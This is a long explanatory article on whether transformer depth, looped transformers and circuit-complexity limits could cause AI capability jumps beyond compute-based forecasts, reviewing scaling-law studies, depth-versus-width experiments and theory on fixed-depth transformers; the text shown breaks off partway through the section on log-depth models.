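# Model depth, looped transformers and forecasts of AI capability jumps

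## What do compute-based forecasts assume about a model's shape?

Compute-based forecasts predict how capable future AI systems will be from the amount of computation developers will use to train them. They rely on a pattern seen in large language models, the neural networks behind systems such as ChatGPT and Claude. As training computation has grown by many orders of magnitude, these models have become steadily better at predicting text, and models that predict text better have usually scored higher on tests of knowledge and reasoning. Forecasters project the growth of computation and use this pattern to estimate future performance. Their calculations include a model's size but normally leave out its shape, meaning how developers divide that size between the number of layers and the width of each layer.

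Shape might matter because a model with more layers performs more sequential steps before it answers, and some problems seem to need their steps done in order. A developer who found a way to add such steps with little extra compute could then build a model much more capable than its training compute would suggest. One candidate is the looped transformer, which runs the same block of layers several times.

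### Layers, width and the forward pass

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which process text as tokens (words or pieces of words). A transformer turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which mixes in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward part, which then transforms each token's vector separately. Depth is the number of layers, and width is the length of the vector. After the last layer, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. One run from input to these probabilities is called a forward pass.

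Parameters are the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, give the count for the standard design: 4 × width² in the attention part of a layer and 8 × width² in the feed-forward part. For the whole model this comes to

N ≈ 12 × layers × width²

without the tables that convert tokens into vectors. Doubling the layers doubles N, while doubling the width quadruples it.

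Adding layers to a model lengthens the chain of steps that must run in order, while widening the layers mostly adds work that can run in parallel. The tenth layer takes the output of the ninth as its input, so it can't start until the ninth has finished. Within a layer, most of the work is matrix multiplication, where each number in the result is a separate sum, and a chip with thousands of arithmetic units can calculate many of those sums at the same time. A layer isn't fully parallel, because its feed-forward part has to wait for its attention part.

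A model can also get a longer chain of computation by writing out intermediate steps before its answer and reading them back as input, which is called chain of thought. After each forward pass, the software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. A model with 80 layers that writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning can therefore run its computation through the stack a thousand times in sequence, although each pass adds only one token to the text for later passes to read. Anyone arguing that depth limits a model has to account for chain of thought.

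### Loss and training compute

Developers first train a model to predict the next token in a very large body of text, a stage called pretraining. Loss measures how badly the model predicts. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the example sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate", and the loss for that token is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. The average over all the tokens in a test text is the cross-entropy loss, also called log-perplexity. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 and one quarter gives 1.39, so lower loss is better.

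Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. For each token, the forward pass takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter, takes about four. Kaplan and colleagues add these to estimate total training compute as C ≈ 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.

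A scaling law connects these quantities. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained more than 400 transformers with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters and fitted their losses to the form

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

with E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, since nobody can fully predict text. The second term is the penalty for a finite number of parameters, and the third is the penalty for a finite amount of training.

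They used their results to design a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. The fitted formula gives it a loss of 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94. An older model, Gopher, used roughly the same compute but had 280 billion parameters and only 300 billion training tokens, and the formula gives it a loss of 1.99. In practice, Chinchilla beat Gopher across a large range of tests. The absolute losses are specific to the text and tokens of that study, so they can't be compared with losses measured on other text.

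The formula does not include depth. Hoffmann and colleagues list the ratio of width to depth among the choices that matter in training a model, but they based it on earlier work and rules of thumb, and made their models slightly shallower than one earlier analysis advised because shallower models ran faster on their hardware. They had some reason to leave depth out, since Kaplan's group had already found that shape barely affected the loss of models of equal size.

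### From a compute trend to a date

The forecast starts from the growth rate of training compute, which Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts at fivefold a year for frontier language models since 2020.

The scaling law can be used to predict loss from that growth in compute. Hoffmann's group found that developers should split extra compute about equally between parameters and tokens, so a fivefold increase multiplies each by roughly 2.2. Starting from Chinchilla, one year of growth at the trend lowers the predicted loss from 1.94 to 1.88, a drop of about 0.05 before rounding.

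Most people can't interpret a loss, so forecasters next need to link it to test scores. Some skip the loss and fit scores directly to compute. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected scores for thousands of finished models and fitted an S-shaped curve for each of six benchmarks, with about 98% of the models falling below it. At 10²⁴ operations, the curve for the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems, is at 54%. They then checked curves from one period against models released in the next. On four of the benchmarks, the share of new models under the curve stayed within two percentage points of the target, but on MATH newer models kept exceeding the curve. Forecasts also have a limited range. In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025), forecasts of pass rates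 were useful when the models in the fit had at least about a hundredth of the target model's compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, that allows forecasts just under three years ahead.

Single benchmarks also stop measuring progress once models score near the maximum. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) avoids this by combining many benchmarks into one long-running capability scale. Another common measure is the time horizon used by the research organisation METR, which is the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI agent completes with a 50% success rate.

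The last step is to forecast a date. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) note that compute and time horizon both grew exponentially from 2019 to 2025. From this they derive that the two growth rates are proportional, so halving compute growth would halve horizon growth. When they use OpenAI's spending projections, under which growth slows after about 2028, their forecast for agents that complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability moves from 2029 to 2033.

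Their model makes the time horizon Y a function of A × C, where C is training compute and A is a multiplier for better algorithms (a different A from the constant in the loss formula). Specifically, log Y = α + γ(log A + log C), so doubling A has the same effect on Y as doubling C. A new architecture could enter the model only through A, which covers both a better data mix and a deeper network, and which grows smoothly with the compute that laboratories spend on experiments. The model therefore handles a stream of small improvements well but has no way to represent a single large one. Epoch AI's *direct approach interactive model*, an older forecasting tool that produces a probability for each year, has a similar structure. It combines a compute requirement, algorithmic progress, investment, and the cost and availability of hardware.

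The multiplier matters a lot in practice. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that its frontier models have mostly used no more than 10²⁶ operations, and often considerably fewer. A forecaster who looked only at C would have trouble explaining these models' progress.

### Two models of the same size

*The Depth Delusion* (Fahim and Karim, 2026) describes two models that illustrate the omission. One has 10 layers and a width of 8,192, and the other has 80 layers and a width of 2,900. If a developer trains both on 160 billion tokens, the formulas above give the following.

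| | Shallow and wide | Deep and narrow |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 10 | 80 |
| Width | 8,192 | 2,900 |
| Parameters | 8.05 billion | 8.07 billion |
| Training operations | 7.73 × 10²¹ | 7.75 × 10²¹ |
| Predicted loss | 2.164 | 2.163 |

The small gap in loss comes entirely from the second model's 20 million extra parameters. Every later step of the forecast starts from compute or loss, so the two models get the same predicted benchmark score and date, even though a token passes through eight times as many layers in the second model.

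Shape does affect the compute needed for a forward pass in one respect. Attention compares each token with the others in the text, which adds about 2 × layers × text length × width operations per token. Kaplan's group dropped this term because it was small for their 1,024-token texts. It grows with the length of the text, and for the deep, narrow model it equals all the other operations at about 35,000 tokens. The deep model therefore needs more compute than the other model on long documents.

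Models with equal loss can differ in ability once developers have finished training them, so the table does not settle the matter. After pretraining comes reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. Kaplan, of the 2020 scaling laws and now chief science officer at Anthropic, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss does not depend on this second stage. A table in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of that post, shows how much ability can vary at nearly the same loss. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss and scored 130, 133 and 140 on a capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904 and scored 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, 0.876 against 0.902, but scored twelve points lower.

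Chain of thought partly explains the abilities of o1 and o3, which write out long reasoning before they answer. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that this reasoning does not reduce perplexity, so ability can change a lot while loss stays the same. Nothing in these figures ties any of the change to depth, though, and crediting depth with a gain would first require ruling out reinforcement learning and written reasoning.

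### What counts as a jump

AI Impacts, a research group that studied sudden advances in the history of technology, measures their size in years of progress at the previous rate. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a quantity that stands at 600, has been rising by 2 a year, and reaches 800 five years later because of a new development. The 200-unit rise equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, so subtracting the 5 years that passed gives a jump of 95 years. Because of this subtraction, a long pause followed by a catch-up to the old trend doesn't count as a jump. The group's *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) found ten jumps of more than 100 years on some measure. The group searched for abrupt cases, so its list doesn't show how common they are.

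A capability jump, in the same sense, is a gain that arrives at once and equals years of progress at the measure's earlier rate. The numbers are smaller in AI because progress is already fast. Epoch AI's capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. A new model that appeared six months after the previous leader and scored 21 points higher would represent a year and a half of progress in half a year, a jump of one year. But the size of the jump depends on the baseline, and against the 6 points a year that Epoch AI gives for non-reasoning models, the same gain would be a jump of three years.

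A jump is also different from a faster trend. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining losses of 13 of its models, and Pachocki (2026) argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that loss is the right common measure of progress. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these losses in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is about seven times as fast. A forecaster who sees a bend like this can forecast from the new slope, but a jump is a step that can't be predicted from the slope before it.

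Even a real jump in capability over time may fit a compute-based forecast, if the developer used far more compute on that model. A jump at fixed compute would contradict the forecast. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a new kind of architecture could raise their curves, in which case far more than the expected 2% of new models would land above them. A new training recipe would produce the same pattern, so the pattern alone would not identify the cause.

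A slow increase in model depth could not cause a capability jump beyond the compute trend. Larger models have usually been deeper too, so the trend already includes whatever the added layers contributed, and extending it extends that contribution. Depth could cause a jump only if deeper models gained abilities that models of another shape would not gain from the same compute, and if developers could add a great deal of depth within a model generation or two.

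## At equal size, does a deeper or a wider model do better?

Depth has little effect on average loss across the model shapes that developers normally use. Very shallow and very narrow models do worse, and in a careful comparison at equal compute, deeper models did modestly better. The effect of depth is much larger on synthetic reasoning problems, where four layers are far too few but eight provide most of the gain.

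### Loss across shapes

In 2020, Kaplan's group held the number of parameters fixed and varied the ratio of width to depth about 40-fold, and the loss changed by only a few percent. A model with 6 layers and a width of 4,288 had a loss within 3% of that of a model with 48 layers and a width of 1,600.

A difference of a few percent matters because loss falls slowly as models grow. In the same paper, loss is proportional to N^−0.076, so lowering it by 3% normally takes about 1.5 times as many parameters. But the 3% gap was between two models with very different shapes, and few developers would choose 6 layers for a model with over a billion parameters.

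Fahim and Karim dispute that shape barely matters. They trained 30 transformers with 2 to 80 layers on general web text, the largest with about 7 billion parameters. The table gives losses for their three largest sizes in nats, units based on natural logarithms.

| Parameters | Shallowest model | Best model | Deepest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 billion | 12 layers, 2.847 | 24 layers, 2.821 | 80 layers, 2.978 |
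| About 3 billion | 16 layers, 2.553 | 40 layers, 2.519 | 72 layers, 2.681 |
| About 7 billion | 32 layers, 2.298 | 32 layers, 2.298 | 64 layers, 2.417 |

At 7 billion parameters, the researchers trained only two models, and the 64-layer one had a loss 0.12 nats higher. By Kaplan's exponent, halving a model's parameters would raise the loss by roughly the same amount. They also found that adding layers to much smaller models without changing the width could raise the loss. At a width of 512, a 24-layer model had 25% more parameters than a 16-layer model, but its loss was 0.033 nats higher. With 32 layers, the loss fell most of the way back to that of the 16-layer model.

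Their explanation is what they call gradient starvation. The backward pass runs from the last layer to the first and computes a gradient for each parameter, which measures how a small change in that parameter would change the loss. After 1,000 training steps, Fahim and Karim found that gradients shrank roughly exponentially toward the first layer, and shrank faster in narrow models. The first layers of a deep, narrow model would therefore learn very little, even though they use as much compute as the others.

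Most of Fahim and Karim's data agree with Kaplan's result. At 1 billion parameters, the models with 12, 24 and 48 layers have losses within 1% of each other, and the penalty only becomes clear at 64 layers. In the 7-billion pair, the deeper model had 7% fewer parameters and used 10% less compute, though Kaplan's exponent suggests that the missing parameters explain only about a tenth of the gap. The more serious problem is that Fahim and Karim used the same peak learning rate for every shape. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters, and a rate that suits 16 layers may be wrong for 80, so some of the penalty for depth could come from poorly chosen settings. They also trained each model only once.

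McLeish, Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2025), in *Gemstones*, handled the settings more carefully. They trained 22 models with 50 million to 2 billion parameters and 3 to 80 layers, each on 350 billion tokens. They chose the learning rate and starting weights using a scheme designed to carry over across model shapes. They also counted operations with their own function, because the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token is inaccurate for very wide or very narrow models.

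At equal compute, their deeper models had lower loss and scored higher on benchmarks. Among the models with 1 billion parameters, for example, average accuracy rose as the number of layers increased from 8 to 18 to 36. The ranking by loss was the same on four collections of web text. When the team measured compute in GPU-hours instead of operations, though, wider models did better. Their software split each layer across many chips, which works best with wide layers, and they note that other ways of dividing the work might change this result.

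These two sets of experiments conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Both found that very shallow models do worse, and they differ mainly on where extra depth begins to hurt. At 1 billion parameters, the deepest Gemstones model has 36 layers, and Fahim and Karim's losses also improve up to 24 layers and are barely worse at 48. At 2 billion parameters, the Gemstones models still improved with depth up to 50 layers, while Fahim and Karim's 3-billion-parameter models were already getting worse by 56.

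### How fast should depth grow with size?

Fahim and Karim propose that the best depth grows as C^0.12 and the best width as C^0.34, where C is training compute. With a hundred times more compute, the best model would then have 1.7 times as many layers and be 4.8 times as wide.

Fahim and Karim derived these exponents from a loss formula rather than fitting them to the 30 models. The formula includes a penalty for excess depth, but the derivation sets it to zero. Without the penalty, the formula depends on shape only through layers × width², so it predicts the same loss for all models of a given size, and no shape is best. Putting the values they name into their general expression also gives about 0.28 for both exponents, not 0.12 and 0.34.

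The version of the formula that they did fit to the models has a typical error of 0.113 nats, almost as large as the 0.12-nat gap at 7 billion parameters. Their rule of thumb is never to use more layers than about 2.5 times the natural logarithm of the width. The rule would allow about 20 layers in their best 3-billion-parameter model, which has 40. Their claim that GPT-3, with 96 layers, is about four times too deep relies on nearly the same formula.

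Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, found the opposite pattern. They trained models in 152 shapes at twelve sizes, from 300,000 to 50 million parameters, and the best depth rose from 6 layers at the smallest size to 40 at the largest. Their fitted curve is

best number of layers ≈ 5.3 × (parameters in millions)^0.46

with width growing only as the 0.27 power of parameters. Extended to 50 billion parameters, the curve would recommend about 760 layers. The authors limit it to the sizes they measured, and point out that they matched parameters without matching compute or tuning the settings for each depth.

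A third estimate comes from Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*. They took Hoffmann's loss formula and split the term for parameters into one for width and one for depth:

L = E + a/width^0.98 + b/layers^1.2 + c/D^0.30

Here D is again the number of training tokens. For a fixed value of layers × width², the sum of the width and depth terms is smallest when the number of layers grows roughly as the 0.8 power of the width. The fit uses about 200 data points from Hoffmann's models and has an uncertainty of 0.3 on the depth exponent. But McLeish's group shows that these models mostly became wider and deeper together, which makes the effects of width and depth hard to separate.

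Expressing all three estimates as a power of width makes the disagreement easy to see.

| Source | Basis | Best depth grows as | Change in layers when width doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fahim and Karim | Derived from a loss formula | width^0.35 | × 1.3 |
| Liu and colleagues | Fit to Hoffmann's models | width^0.8 | × 1.7 |
| Sun and colleagues | 152 shapes of small models | width^1.7 | × 3.2 |

There may be no single correct exponent. *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (2025) mathematically analyzes a simplified transformer that learns to fit lines from examples. The loss has separate terms for width and depth, so enlarging only one eventually stops helping. The best depth grows as width^ν, where ν measures how quickly the variance of the data falls from its largest component to its smaller ones, so the exponent would vary with the kind of data. Even well-studied exponents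 can be unstable. When McLeish's group refitted the exponent relating the best parameter count to compute, it ranged from 0.46 to 0.80 depending on the checkpoints and the fitting method. None of these rules is reliable enough to predict the best depth for a model a thousand times larger.

### Why extra layers may add little

A transformer layer computes an update and adds it to the vector it receives, so the vector after layer 40 is the sum of the original input and 40 updates. In Pre-LN (or Pre-Norm), the design that most language models use, each layer rescales a copy of the vector to a standard size and computes its update from that copy.

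This makes training stable but weakens the later layers. The running sum keeps growing while each new update stays about the same size, so a late layer changes the sum by a smaller fraction than an early one. In a very deep model, the last layers can pass their input through almost unchanged. Researchers call this the curse of depth. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) varied only the number of layers, from 12 to 32, and found that the deeper models used their layers less effectively. *Mix-LN* (2024) removed single layers from a Pre-LN model with 130 million parameters and found that performance barely dropped for most layers after the first.

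Liu's group compared three possible explanations of what the middle layers of trained models do. Each layer might build on the results of the one before, so that deeper models can represent more complex ideas. The layers might instead take small steps along a smooth path, which a model with more layers would follow more accurately. Or many similar layers might each roughly estimate the same correction, with their errors partly cancelling when the model adds the estimates together.

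To tell these possibilities apart, the paper measured how far each layer rotates a token's vector. In Pythia-410m, a small open language model, the middle layers rotated 99.6% of tokens by small and similar amounts. In deeper Pythia models, each rotation was smaller, roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers. This counts against the possibility that each layer forms new ideas, because such layers would not just make smaller updates when a model had more of them. Consecutive updates also pointed in nearly unrelated directions, which does not fit a smooth path. Averaging is therefore the best explanation, though the paper suggests that the first and last layers may do something different.

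Averaging would explain why the depth term in the loss formula falls roughly as one over the number of layers. Doubling from 40 to 80 layers would halve that part of the loss, and doubling again to 160 would reduce it by only half as much. The returns shrink smoothly, with no threshold at which the model gains a new ability.

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) studied much larger models, mainly the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. They skipped one layer at a time and measured how much the later layers' updates changed. Skipping a layer in the first half of the model changed those updates a lot. Skipping one in the second half changed them little and barely affected the processing of later tokens, but it still changed the prediction for the current token. The second half therefore seems to mainly adjust the probabilities for the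 next token.

They then tested whether a model uses more of its layers on harder problems, using maths problems of varying difficulty and questions that require chaining several facts, and found no sign of this. They also compared two Qwen 2.5 models, with 1.5 billion and 14 billion parameters. Layers at the same relative position matched best, as if the larger model had spread the same computation over more layers. The samples were small, with 10 maths problems in most experiments and 20 examples at each level of difficulty, so the team could have missed deeper computation that happens only rarely.

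Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, reached similar conclusions for Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. The share of layers that contributed substantially stayed about the same as models grew, so the larger models used more layers in absolute terms. Training a model to write long chains of thought did not raise the share. They infer that such models reason better because they write more text, not because they do deeper computation for each token.

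There is also some evidence that depth helps large models. Csordás's group compared 132 openly available models and found that the deeper ones generally scored higher, even after controlling for other measures of scale. This correlation may not be causal, since developers who build deeper models may also have better data or training methods.

How well a model uses its layers also depends on how developers train it. *IMU-1* (2026) describes one proposed fix for the curse of depth, which divides the rescaled vector at layer l by √l so that later updates are not lost in a growing sum. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) tested this fix and found that it did not make later layers contribute more. Starting with a shallow model and adding layers during training did increase their contribution, in models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters.

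The depth at which extra layers start to hurt also depends on the design. *LayerRoPE* (2026) compares several designs at up to 512 layers, tuning the learning rate separately for each design and depth. Two designs got worse beyond 96 layers. Pre-Norm, the design that Fahim and Karim used, kept improving up to 256 layers, and the paper's new design had the lowest loss at every depth. Chen and Wei (2026), in *Post-LayerNorm Is Back*, found that a different design beat Pre-LN at every depth from 64 to 1,024 layers.

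These experiments make it unlikely that transformers in general have a depth limit at 16 or 40 layers. But they test whether very deep models can train well, not whether the same parameters would work better in wider layers.

### Depth on reasoning problems

The clearest evidence for depth comes from synthetic problems, where researchers control exactly what a model has seen. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, generated school-style maths problems about quantities that depend on each other, such as the number of backpacks in each classroom. A program drew a random network of dependencies, wrote one sentence for each dependency and shuffled the sentences. The researchers kept the numbers small by doing all arithmetic modulo 23, so only the remainder after division by 23 counted.

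They trained small transformers from scratch on only these problems. In the harder set, training problems needed at most 21 operations and test problems up to 32, so a model could not succeed by copying a solution of the same length. The training and test sets also shared no solution patterns.

The team compared models with 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 layers, each in a smaller version and a larger one with about twice as many parameters. The figures below are percentages of correct solutions. The last column is for the longest problems, with the question placed after the description.

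| Layers | Width | Relative size | Average accuracy | Accuracy at 32 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,920 | 2 | 68.6 | 27.3 |
| 8 | 960 | 1 | 90.3 | 82.2 |
| 20 | 576 | 1 | 94.0 | 87.4 |

The 8-layer and 20-layer models both easily beat a 4-layer model of twice their size, but going from 8 to 20 layers added less than four points on average. Making the models larger at a fixed depth of 8 or more helped even less in most cases. Doubling the size of the 8-layer model raised its average to 91.3, and doubling the size of the 20-layer model raised its average to 94.7. A transformer can therefore be too shallow for a task, but these results don't show that a model with 80 layers would gain much from having 160.

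Depth mattered here even though the models wrote out their solutions step by step. The training solutions contained only the steps needed for the answer, so before writing the first line, a model had to work out within its forward pass which quantities it would need. The team tested this by training simple classifiers to predict from each layer whether a quantity was necessary. Classifiers on the early layers were accurate for quantities one or two steps from the question, and those on the later layers were accurate for quantities further away.

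Ye's group cautions that a model would need less depth if the training solutions included the planning as written text. They also note that a model does not need a separate layer for each planning step, because one layer can carry out more than one.

In *The Impact of Depth on Compositional Generalization in Transformer Language Models*, Petty and colleagues (2023) tested compositional generalization, the ability to combine familiar words and structures in new ways. They built models in three sizes, with 41 million, 134 million and 374 million parameters, and traded depth for width within each size. After training the models on general text, they trained them further on four tasks, including turning sentences into logical formulas and active sentences into passive ones.

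Petty and colleagues found that deeper models generalized better, but most of the benefit came from the first few layers, and performance on several tasks soon stopped improving. Because running time grows almost in proportion to the number of layers, they recommended making transformers shallower than usual for their size.

Other kinds of reasoning may respond differently to depth. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* (Minegishi, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a synthetic test of analogy. Two groups of invented objects share the same pattern of relations, and a model must work out which object in one group corresponds to a given object in the other. The same models also had to combine two known relations to reach a new conclusion.

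Larger models were consistently better at combining relations, but not at analogies, where adding layers sometimes made performance worse. Extra width could also hurt, since models with a width of 128 or 256 often learned the analogies, while those with a width of 512 had more trouble with them. The authors caution that the harm from depth may come from using the same training settings for every model, a weakness shared by Fahim and Karim's experiments. The result is therefore weak evidence that depth itself harms analogy, but it is a reason not to assume that depth helps every kind of reasoning.

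### Could average loss hide the benefit?

Ye's group suggests that Kaplan's group saw so little effect from shape because mathematical reasoning makes up a tiny part of ordinary training text. Even a large improvement on it might barely change the average loss. For example, if 1% of tokens required reasoning and extra depth lowered the loss on those tokens by 0.5 nats, a very large gain, the average loss would fall by 0.005 nats. That is smaller than the measurement error that Fahim and Karim estimate for each of their large models.

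Several earlier results fit this explanation, including some that McLeish's group collects in a review. One study of models trained only on mathematics found that the best width was about 5 times the number of layers, whereas the best of Fahim and Karim's large models, trained on general text, had widths between about 60 and 130 times the number of layers. Another study found that shape hardly affected pretraining loss but strongly affected performance after further training on specific tasks. Petty's group found that better language modelling could not fully explain why their deeper models did better.

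The Gemstones results are less favourable to the idea. The deeper models had lower average loss, so loss reflected at least part of their advantage. A single curve also predicted benchmark error from loss fairly well across all the model shapes. The points scattered around the curve more than in earlier work, which Gemstones attributes to its wide range of shapes, so shape may have had some effect beyond loss. But the benchmarks mostly tested knowledge and common sense, so they might not have shown a benefit limited to long chains of reasoning.

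More layers also don't guarantee that a model will use them to reason, as the studies of Llama and Qwen show. Training data may be part of the reason. When Csordás and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on maths problems alone, the models did use later layers for later steps. They used more of their layers when training scored them only on the answers rather than on predicting the questions too. On one set of longer problems, scoring only the answers raised a standard transformer's accuracy from 41% to 48%. In most of the Llama examples, further training on maths didn't lead the model to use later layers for later steps, so a model may need to learn this from the start.

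The explanation is therefore plausible, but the synthetic experiments can't show how large the hidden benefit is in a general language model. To measure it, researchers would have to train deep and shallow models of equal size on the same general text, with suitable settings for each, and report their loss on reasoning passages separately. Even a real benefit might add little to a forecast, because the largest gains in these experiments came at depths that large models passed long ago. Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers, ten times as many as the model that solved 90% of Ye's problems.

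## What can a fixed number of layers not compute?

Complexity theory, which studies the time and hardware that problems require, can sometimes show that a transformer of a given depth cannot solve a problem, whatever its parameters. Experiments only show which problems particular trained models have solved. If a widely believed conjecture is true, a model with a fixed number of layers must fail on some simple step-by-step problems once the input is long enough. But for many of these problems, the number of layers needed grows very slowly with input length, and 60 layers are enough for most realistic cases.

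### Circuits and the class TC⁰

A circuit is a network of gates that turns input bits into an output. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one of them is, and a NOT gate flips its input. The size of a circuit is its number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. Gates that don't depend on each other can work at the same time, so depth measures how long the computation takes with enough hardware. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) explains that circuits are a good model for transformers because a transformer also does a fixed number of highly parallel steps.

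A circuit handles inputs of only one length, so theorists study families with a separate circuit for each length n. TC⁰ is the class of problems that can be solved by a family whose depth is the same for every n and whose size grows no faster than some polynomial, such as n². The gates can take any number of inputs and include majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. Majority gates make counting easy, so TC⁰ includes tasks such as adding a long list of numbers or checking whether a string has an odd number of ones.

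Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC⁰. They assumed that every number inside the model has at most c × log n bits, where n is the number of input tokens and c is a constant. This is enough for a token to store the positions of a few other tokens (20 bits can pick out any position in a million-token text), but not the whole text.

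The proof builds a circuit that simulates the transformer layer by layer. A string of c × log n bits has only about nᶜ possible values, so a circuit of depth 3 and polynomial size can hold a lookup table for any function of it. Lookup tables can therefore replace the feed-forward part and the comparisons between tokens. Attention also adds up contributions from all n tokens, which threshold circuits can do in some constant depth s. A transformer with d layers becomes a circuit of depth 3 + (9 + 2s) × d, and this depth doesn't depend on the length of the text.

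*Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) shows that a fixed-depth transformer stays within TC⁰ even if its width and numerical precision grow polynomially with the input length, because extra width and precision only add space for intermediate values.

To turn this into a limit on transformers, we need a problem outside TC⁰, and the theory relies on conjectures to identify one. Most theorists believe that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, a class of circuits whose gates have at most two inputs and whose depth grows with log n. Nobody had proved this by October 2026, when *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) still listed it as a conjecture. If it is true, fixed-depth transformers cannot solve the hardest problems in NC¹ on inputs of every length. Under similar conjectures, they also cannot solve systems of linear equations or decide whether two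 points in a network are connected. These limits apply to a single forward pass, and the theorem does not cover a model that reads back its own written steps.

### Following a chain of pointers

Suppose a text describes 20 boxes in order, and each box contains the number of an earlier box. Box 20 contains 17, box 17 contains 15, and the chain continues through 12, 9, 8, 5, 3 and 1. The task is to start at box 20 and follow the numbers through eight steps. A person would open eight boxes one after another, because the number in each box determines which one to open next.

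A transformer can do this in fewer steps because attention lets the token for each box fetch information from the box whose number it has stored, and all the boxes can do this at once. At the start, each box stores the number one hop away. In the next layer, box 20 replaces 17 with 15, the number stored at box 17, so it now has the number two hops away. In the same layer, box 15 stores 9, which is two hops from it. In the following layer, box 20 fetches that 9 from box 15 and moves ahead two hops at once, to the number four hops from box 20.

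| Step | Box that box 20 reads | Number it then stores | Hops covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | its own contents | 17 | 1 |
| First doubling | 17 | 15 | 2 |
| Second doubling | 15 | 9 | 4 |
| Third doubling | 9 | 1 | 8 |

Each layer doubles the distance, so following k pointers takes about log₂ k layers, or 20 layers for a million pointers. If k isn't a power of two, the model can combine jumps of different lengths, such as 8 + 4 + 1 for 13 hops. Every box does a lookup in every layer and most of the results go unused, but a transformer processes all its tokens in parallel anyway.

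Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, studied a version of this task called k-hop induction. The model starts at the last token of a text and makes k hops. In each hop, it finds the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token and moves to the token that followed it. For example, the string "baebcabebdea" ends in "a". The previous "a" is followed by "b", so one hop gives "b". The "b" before that one is followed by "c", so two hops give "c".

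A transformer with ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers can provably compute k hops, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. One attention head per layer and a constant width are enough, provided that numbers have about log n bits and the feed-forward parts can compute any function of a single token's vector. Two layers are therefore enough for one hop, five for eight hops and 21 for a million.

They also showed that much shallower models would fail if a conjecture about networks of computers is true. Suppose many machines, each with a small memory, together hold the connections of a graph and exchange messages in rounds. The conjecture is that they need a number of rounds proportional to log n to tell one ring of n nodes from two rings of n/2 nodes. A transformer layer is similar to a round of messages. If the conjecture holds and k grows as a fixed power of the text length, at most its square root, then a k-hop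 model needs a number of layers proportional to log k unless its width times its number of heads grows almost as fast as k.

Sanford and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained transformers with 2 to 6 layers on texts of 100 tokens, with up to 16 hops. Four layers were enough for up to 4 hops, five for up to 8 and six for up to 16. The models' attention patterns closely matched the intermediate steps of the doubling method. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) extends the idea to graph search with backtracking, and shows that the distance a model can look ahead grows exponentially with depth while its width stays close to linear.

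### Letting depth grow with the input

*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) studies transformers that repeat a block of layers about log₂ n times for an input of length n, so their depth increases slightly as the input gets longer. The paper proves that these models can solve two kinds of problem that fixed-depth transformers probably cannot.

One is recognizing regular languages, which are sets of strings that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can check in one pass. Tracking five cups as they are shuffled is an example. Any two moves in a row amount to a single rearrangement of the cups, so the model can use the same doubling that works for pointers, merging neighbouring moves into pairs, then pairs into fours, and so on.

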